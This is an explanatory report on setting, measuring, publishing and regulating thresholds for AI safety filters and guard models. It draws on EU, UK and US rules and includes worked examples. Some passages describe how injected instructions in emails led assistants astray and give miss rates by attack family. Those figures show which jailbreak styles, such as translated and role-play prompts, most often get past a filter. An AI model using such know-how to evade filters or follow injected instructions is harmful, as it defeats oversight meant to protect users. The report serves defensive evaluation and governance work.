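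The original code estimated the error rates at 0.5 by drawing a straight line between the rates at the nearest thresholds on its list, instead of counting decisions. This version of the filter gives only two different scores. It flags 1.5% of legitimate replies with the threshold at the higher score and all of them with the threshold at the lower score. The code's estimate fell about halfway between, at 50%, a rate that no threshold produces. Direct counting changed at least one of the two error rates in all 21 versions, although some changes were small. For the version that uses all three similarity measures, the false-positive rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. AUROC could not have revealed the mistake because it does not depend on a threshold.

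Xiao also tested whether a new threshold would keep false alarms low on other legitimate tasks. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 legitimate replies for calibration, and the rule allowed at most three false alarms. The chosen thresholds produced none. Xiao then changed the wording of the requests and the format of the source messages. The filter flagged 15 of Luna's 192 new replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

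The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If the replies were all independent, sampling error would put the false-positive rate above 1.9% only about one time in forty. Treating each template as a single example raises that limit to about 14%, which could explain Luna's result but not Sol's. In an earlier experiment, where calibration and test replies shared their templates, the recalibrated filter flagged no legitimate test replies, so a developer who ran only that experiment would have reported a false-positive rate of zero.

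The stricter threshold also made the filter nearly useless. Nineteen of Luna's replies carried an injected instruction that two later assistants followed. The filter caught 11 of these replies at a threshold of 0.5 and only one after recalibration. The sample is small and the emails are synthetic. Half of the legitimate tasks asked for quotation or reuse of a template, which this filter is especially likely to flag, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary correspondence.

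### A minimum report

The table shows a short example report for an invented filter on a general-purpose chatbot. Brackets give 95% intervals. The interval for the calibration procedure comes from the Beta law, and the one for the overall miss rate comes from the normal model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Guard version 3 on assistant version 7; blocks prompts that score above the threshold |
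| Target | 1% of legitimate prompts |
| Selection rule | 20th-highest calibration score |
| Calibration set | 2,000 legitimate prompts from live traffic, one per user, 1–14 September 2026 |
| False-positive rates this procedure can produce | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| False-positive rate of the threshold in use | 62 of 5,000 later prompts: 1.24% (0.95% to 1.59%) |
| General prompts | 33 of 4,700: 0.7% (0.5% to 1.0%) |
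| Biology and medicine | 15 of 200: 7.5% (4% to 12%) |
| Computer security | 14 of 100: 14% (8% to 22%) |
| Miss rate, with the threshold set again in each resample | 172 of 400 test attacks: 43% (35% to 51%) |
| Plainly worded attacks missed | 60 of 200: 30% (24% to 37%) |
| Role-play attacks missed | 62 of 120: 52% (42% to 61%) |
| Translated attacks missed | 50 of 80: 62.5% (51% to 73%) |
| Missed attacks among those the assistant would answer | 60 of 90: 67% (56% to 76%) |
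| The figures lapse if | the guard, assistant or prompt format changes; a new attack family appears; a monthly check flags fewer than 4 or more than 17 of 1,000 fresh legitimate prompts; or six months pass |

The report gives two ranges for false positives, one for customers using the current threshold and one for those who expect the operator to recalibrate. An interval for missed attacks calculated with a fixed threshold would run only from 38% to 48%.

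The rows for separate groups often matter more than the overall range. A security company that read only the overall figure of 1.24% would not expect one in seven of its prompts to fail. The list of conditions under which the threshold stops being valid covers risks that no interval from this data can capture, such as the change of tasks that made Xiao's thresholds fail.

### Reasons to publish

Outsiders who don't know a filter's error rates can misjudge the model behind it. The article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the test, taking it from second place to 94th. On a test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% for tasks its safeguards sent to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards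 diverted about 15% of tasks. Published diversion rates by subject would help evaluators tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a strict filter. To compare filters with each other, evaluators would also need results on a shared test set, because each company's traffic is different.

Figures also let others test an operator's claims, which they can't do if the operator only calls its filter "conservative". For example, if an operator promises a 1% false-positive rate and a large independent sample of the same kind of traffic shows 5%, the operator has missed its target.

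Customers who set their own thresholds need the figures most. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, lists the threshold it found for each detector and the exact false-positive rate it produces. At commonly used thresholds, neural-network detectors flagged at least 1% of human-written texts, and often more than 10%. A customer who sees such a list knows not to trust the default threshold. The list is only a starting point, though, and *RAID* advises calibrating on human-written text from the domain where the detector will be used.

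### Reasons to hold back

Publishing these figures could help attackers, but some figures would help more than others. The threshold's value is of little use to someone who cannot see scores. False-positive rates are hardly secret, since anyone with an account can estimate them by sending harmless questions and counting the refusals. Miss rates by attack family are more sensitive, because attackers could use them to choose a method. In the invented report, switching from plain requests to translated ones raises an attacker's chance of getting through from 30% to 62.5%.

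Attackers could discover this by trying ten requests of each kind, since the translated ones would get through more often in about 90% of such tests. But they might lose their accounts over those 20 attempts, so the operator has good reason not to publish this information on a subject such as bioweapons. Kramár and colleagues did publish miss rates by type of attack for research versions of their probes. Google used the findings in its live filters, so the company evidently considered that level of detail acceptable for cyberattacks.

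A more serious objection to reporting an interval is that it can falsely reassure readers. A narrow interval looks authoritative, and few readers will ask whether it applies to new traffic. Xiao's zero false alarms in 192 replies, for example, would have produced a very reassuring interval. But leaving the interval out doesn't solve this, because "1%" alone looks even more certain. It is better to state what each interval covers and show results from a deliberately different set of legitimate prompts beside it.

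A large company has less reason than a small one to object to the cost of measuring this uncertainty. At one minute per prompt, labeling the 7,400 prompts in the invented report would take people about 123 hours, and the resampling needs very little computing time. Detailed results for small groups require more work. Estimating the false-positive rate on security prompts to within a quarter of its value would take about 400 such prompts. If they make up 2% of traffic, finding that many means sorting through about 20,000 random prompts, unless the operator can pick out security prompts in advance. A small developer could reasonably publish the overall rates and name the groups it has not measured.

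### Publishing part of the report

One compromise is to publish the error rates but not the threshold. This loses little when the operator controls the filter, since outsiders care about who gets blocked and what gets through. But when a company rents out a guard model and lets customers set thresholds, those customers need a table of error rates at a range of thresholds on a named test set.

Another option is to give the full figures only to independent auditors, which keeps the results for each attack family confidential. Auditors would need the score and label of every test prompt, along with the exact decision rule. Xiao found the mistake in DonkeyRail's rates because the code and test data were public, so all 21 versions could be reconstructed and their decisions counted. An auditor who saw only the published 50% could not have corrected it. Auditors should also publish whether their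 count agrees with the operator's.

Operators can also delay publishing detailed miss rates until they have retired the threshold and checked that the new filter stops the attacks that beat the old one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly described two kinds of attack that had beaten the older filter design when they presented its replacement.

For most filters, the best compromise is to publish everything in the minimum report except the miss rates by attack family on the most dangerous subjects, and to give those to auditors. False-positive rates by group should always be public, because they give attackers little help and a biologist or security researcher needs them before paying for a service that may block much of their work.

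## Who should set and change a threshold, and under what rules?

A published report describes a filter as it was when measured, but the operator can change the threshold afterward, often by editing one number in a configuration file. In the normal model, lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 2.12 stops more attacks but also blocks another 7,000 of every million legitimate prompts. Lawyers and senior managers would probably want to see the draft of a usage policy that turned away that many more requests, but the threshold edit may go through as routine engineering because nobody has trained or released a model.

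A small change to a threshold can have a large effect if many prompts score near it, and a large change can have little effect if few do. A rule that requires approval only for large changes would therefore miss some important changes and flag some trivial ones. Error rates can also change while the threshold stays fixed, as when an update to a Mistral model raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Any useful rule has to apply to the error rates and to everything that changes them.

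### EU law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. These thresholds are most naturally read as pass marks for the test, such as a maximum false-positive rate, and not as the score at which a filter blocks. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and makes providers declare that level in the instructions for use. Recital 74 calls it the "expected level". None of these provisions sets a number or specifies whether a declared figure, such as 1%, is a best estimate or an upper bound.

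Both articles cover only high-risk AI systems, and the filter on a general-purpose chatbot is not normally one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into that category. One is a list of uses in fields such as education, law enforcement and public services. The other covers products, and safety components of products, that need a third-party assessment under EU product-safety law. An ordinary chatbot is not such a product, so its safety filter does not qualify as a safety component of one.

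A filter probably matters under the Act when it is part of a high-risk system, such as a chatbot that marks exams, because the filter's errors then affect how well the whole system works. A company that sells only the filter might still claim Article 6's exemption for a "narrow procedural task", as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

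The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A company that relies on a filter to make its image generator comply with the ban has a legal reason to know the filter's miss rate.

The Digital Services Act, which already applies, comes closer to addressing error rates. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online intermediaries to report indicators of the accuracy and "the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. This requirement covers a guard model that removes posts from a social network. Whether it covers a chatbot's filter depends on whether the chatbot counts as an intermediary, a category designed for services that carry or store what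 their users provide.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law does not specify which data to measure accuracy on or whose judgement counts as correct. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is also useless when harmful content is rare. If one post in a thousand is harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

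### Ofcom's codes

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has written a more detailed rule for setting a detection tool's threshold. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) recommend that certain services look for intimate images shared without consent. The main tool is perceptual hash matching, which turns an image into a short fingerprint and reports a match if the fingerprint is close enough to one on a list of known images. The operating threshold sets how close the fingerprints must be to count as a match.

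Providers should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Recall is the share of harmful items that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Providers should consider the service's risk, the share of detected content that is a false positive and how well their other systems catch these mistakes. They should review the balance at least every six months and record in writing how they struck it. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* use the same wording.

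One provision is unusually clear in treating a tool with a changed threshold as a different tool. When an image matches an unverified fingerprint, the provider should have the image reviewed if it is the first match with that fingerprint "at that configuration of the technology". The first match under a new setting therefore needs review even if reviewers confirmed a match under the old one.

The code has two weaknesses as a model for safety filters. Precision depends on prevalence, so the balance can shift even if the filter hasn't changed. In the first section's day of traffic, a fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.1% would reduce precision from 45% to 7%. Six months is also a long time between reviews. With the steady drift used earlier to compare recalibration windows, a 1% false-positive rate would rise to 2.1% by the next review.

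The amendments went before Parliament in June 2026, and Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* presented them as a way to protect women and girls online. They cover images that people share or find through search, not a chatbot's screening of prompts for jailbreaks. But Ofcom is moving towards tools that resemble guard models. Its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommended that certain services detect child abuse images that nobody has identified before. Matching against a list of known images cannot do that, so services will probably need classifiers that produce scores. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on detecting a wider range of harms.

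Threshold uncertainty comes up most directly in a separate UK scheme for accrediting tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content. Ofcom can order a service to use an accredited tool. In its *Technology notices consultation*, Ofcom asked whether to test candidate tools independently as well as audit their developers' evidence, and in *Annexes 11-14* it proposed benchmarked thresholds for the results. Ofcom chose the audit alone in May 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

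The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) require developers to evaluate the false-positive rate but set no limit on it. Assessors instead give the evidence on each question zero, one or five points. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives examples of questions that assessors may ask. The performance objective has five questions and a pass mark of 80%. The first asks for the mean and variance of the test results. The evidence for the fifth includes how the developer sets confidence thresholds for each type of content, with an analysis of confidence intervals. A developer with full marks on the first four could therefore pass the objective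 without submitting anything about thresholds.

Applicants for re-accreditation would list the significant changes since last time. The form's examples, bug fixes and algorithm improvements, do not cover a new threshold. Cyacomb, which makes detection tools, asked Ofcom which changes would take a product outside its accreditation, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026).

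### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The 2023 version advises organisations to include measures of uncertainty in their performance assessments, which would cover a filter's error rates, but it gives no specific advice on operating thresholds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also voluntary, is more directly relevant to chatbots. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Under the code, developers should leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, partly because safeguards may work less well than expected. Developers choose the size of the margin, and could reasonably widen it if a filter's miss rate is uncertain.

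None of these laws, codes and frameworks specifies what an operator should do when the measured range for a threshold includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the same question about the AI Act and leave it open. They expect the technical standard now in preparation to cover procedures and leave acceptable error levels to providers. For now, a chatbot's operator writes most of the rules that govern its filter's threshold.

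### Controls inside the company

The table gives a possible set of rules for the hypothetical chatbot filter from the previous section, which had a 1% target and a threshold set at the 20th-highest of 2,000 calibration scores.

| Control | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | One named executive sets the target and the limits; engineers compute the threshold but cannot change either |
| Version | Every threshold has a number and a record of the guard, assistant, prompt format, calibration set, selection rule, measured rates and approver |
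| Limits | False positives: 1.5% overall and 15% in any named group; misses: 45% of test attacks |
| Triggers for review | A new guard, assistant or prompt format; a new attack family; a monthly count outside its normal range |
| Tightening | The engineer on call may act alone, up to a 5% false-positive rate on stored prompts; the change lapses after 72 hours unless the owner renews it |
| Loosening | The owner and one person outside the product team approve it after a fresh test on attacks |
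| Rollback | The previous guard, assistant version and threshold stay ready to run together for 90 days |
| Appeals | A blocked user can ask for a human review and gets an answer within one working day |

The limit has to be looser than the target. By the Beta law, this selection rule produces a false-positive rate above 1% for 47% of calibration sets, so a well-run filter would breach a 1% limit almost half the time. It would breach a 1.5% limit only about 2% of the time.

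Loosening a filter needs more approval than tightening it because customers soon report a filter that is too tight, while missed attacks may go unnoticed. Someone whose bonus depends on user growth should not be able to loosen it without someone else's approval.

Quick tightening still needs a cap and an expiry date. In the normal model, going from a 1% to a 5% false-positive rate raises detection from 57% to 80%, but with a million legitimate prompts a day, it also adds about 120,000 false blocks over 72 hours. Without an expiry date, an emergency setting can easily become permanent, because people fear being blamed if they loosen the filter and another attack follows.

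Before lowering the threshold, the engineer should score a few examples of the new attack. If they score far below the threshold, as the suffix attacks on Llama-3 did, lowering it slightly will block more legitimate users without stopping the attack. This check and the false-positive count on stored prompts each take minutes, so the engineer can do both even when the change is urgent.

Tightening a threshold also gives reviewers more to read. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises providers to assign reviewers according to documented performance and to adjust the number of reviewers as error patterns change. An operator who tightens a threshold without adding reviewers will probably answer appeals late.

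Rollback means restoring the whole combination of assistant, probe and threshold. After the Mistral update, restoring the old threshold would have done nothing, because the threshold had never changed. If the operator cannot restore the old assistant, for instance because customers already depend on the new one, the only remedies are to set a new threshold or replace the probe.

Appeals help the person affected and provide a check on the filter. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's figures to ask whether a rise in enforcement came from over-blocking. The number of appeals had stayed level, but the article argues that answering the question also requires knowing how many succeeded. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the number of complaints, the median time to a decision and the number of reversals. A chatbot operator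 could keep the same three figures for each version of its threshold. A jump in reversals after a change is a reason to re-examine the threshold, even if the monthly count is normal.

### When the measured range straddles the limit

Suppose a monthly check finds that this filter flagged 36 of 2,000 fresh legitimate prompts, or 1.8% (95% interval 1.3% to 2.5%), when the limit is 1.5%. What the operator should do depends on who has the burden of proof. The table is based on the normal model, a prevalence of 0.1%, 95% confidence, and the assumption that the best estimate of each false-positive rate is correct.

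| Burden of proof | Decision | False-positive rate | False blocks per million | Missed attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An objector must show that the rate is over the limit | Keep the threshold | 1.8% | 18,000 | 343 |
| The best estimate decides | Move it to the 30th-highest of the new scores | 1.5% | 15,000 | 371 |
| The operator must show that the rate is within the limit | Move it to the 21st-highest | 1.05% | 10,500 | 424 |

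The first rule would have required a change only if the check flagged at least 40 prompts, while the last would have required one if it flagged more than 20. In a sample of this size, the same written limit of 1.5% can therefore mean anything from 1.0% to almost 2.0%. If a policy states the limit but not the burden of proof, whoever reads the results can choose which of these limits to apply.

Requiring the operator to prove that false blocks stay within a limit favours legitimate users, as the stricter conformal guarantee does. In this example, the requirement lets through 81 more attacks per million requests than leaving the threshold unchanged. Requiring the same proof for the limit on misses would push the threshold down.

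A rule that requires the operator to prove compliance with both limits at once can reject a filter that complies. With 400 test attacks, the operator can show that the miss rate is below 45% only if the filter misses no more than 163. A threshold at the 21st-highest score has a true miss rate of about 42%, which is within the limit, but it would pass that test only about one time in three. Lowering the threshold would make the filter pass more often, but the operator might then be unable to prove that the false-block rate is within its limit. The operator needs more data or a better guard model to resolve this conflict.

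Collecting more data on false blocks takes little work. If the true rate is 1.8%, a sample of about 11,000 prompts has an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 1.5%. Attacks are rare enough that reviewers can treat the prompts that pass as legitimate and read only the 200 or so that the filter flags, which takes a few hours. A sensible rule would give the operator two days to collect that sample and keep the threshold unchanged in the meantime.

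The burden of proof matters much more for misses and for small groups of users, where data is hard to collect. The operator should normally bear that burden, since only the operator can collect the data. On the most dangerous subjects, the operator should not get a grace period like the two days above.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. An AI tool that reads scans may need adjusting after approval, and filing a full new application each time would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, final in December 2024, the maker uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one and what results each must achieve, and assess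 the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one.

A plan for a hypothetical mammogram reader might let the maker reset the threshold for each hospital's scanner, provided the tool catches at least 279 of 300 known cancers. That result would show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 90%. The plan sets the standard of proof and the sample size before anyone has seen the data, so nobody can choose a convenient standard afterwards. Filter operators could do the same, allowing monthly recalibration by a fixed rule without a meeting but requiring one for a new target or a new guard model.

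The comparison fails for attackers because, unlike tumours, they adapt to get past a threshold. A plan works when the maker can list the likely changes in advance, but the most urgent change to a safety filter is usually a response to something nobody listed.

Doctors also learn about many missed cancers eventually, because patients fall ill or come back for another scan. An operator may never hear about a missed attack, so it is harder to tell whether a planned change worked. The FDA approves a device before it goes on sale, which gives every later change an approved baseline. Safety filters generally have no such approval, so at first only the operator would hold itself to its plan.

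### External limits or the operator's discretion

One argument for setting limits from outside is that customers press operators to loosen their filters. Another is that filters that are too strict can harm civil liberties. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, an article published by the Society for Computers and Law, argues that even a small number of false positives can interfere disproportionately with free expression. On that view, a platform's own judgment of the right balance is not enough protection.

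Setting one limit for every service would be crude. By the earlier estimates, Shire and Kim's prompt-injection detector would meet a 2% cap on false positives on a recipe site but exceed it on a tool for security staff. An operator could also meet the cap by attracting more harmless traffic, which would lower the average false-positive rate without helping the people the filter blocks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across the many uses the AI Act covers. Google asked Ofcom for flexibility even over which metrics to submit.

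A strict daily cap could also outlaw the right response to a new attack. If the law allowed at most 1.5% on any day, the emergency setting of 5% would be illegal. A limit of 1.5% on the quarterly average would allow it, since three days at 5% and 87 days at 1% average 1.13%. A regulator would still need separate limits for small groups.

An operator with full discretion can set its limit after seeing the results and so never breach it. Ofcom's audit only partly addresses this, because it grades the quality of a developer's evidence, and a well-documented filter can still perform badly.

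It would be better for the operator to choose its own limits and be legally bound by them. Before launch, the operator would file its limits, sample sizes and burden of proof with a regulator. It could tighten the filter as soon as a new attack appeared, but would have to report the change and the measured false-positive rate within, say, three days. It would have to report any loosening in advance. The regulator could then identify a breach without deciding the right error rate for every chatbot.

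For the few subjects where one miss could contribute to mass casualties, the operator's own limit is not enough, so a government body should set a minimum detection rate and test the filter with attacks the operator has not seen. Governments already do this in some testing of safeguards such as Fable 5's. The minimum should specify how many attacks the test uses and how many the filter may miss. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a filter catches at least 90% of attacks requires no misses in a test of 29 attacks, or at most 21 in a test of 300.
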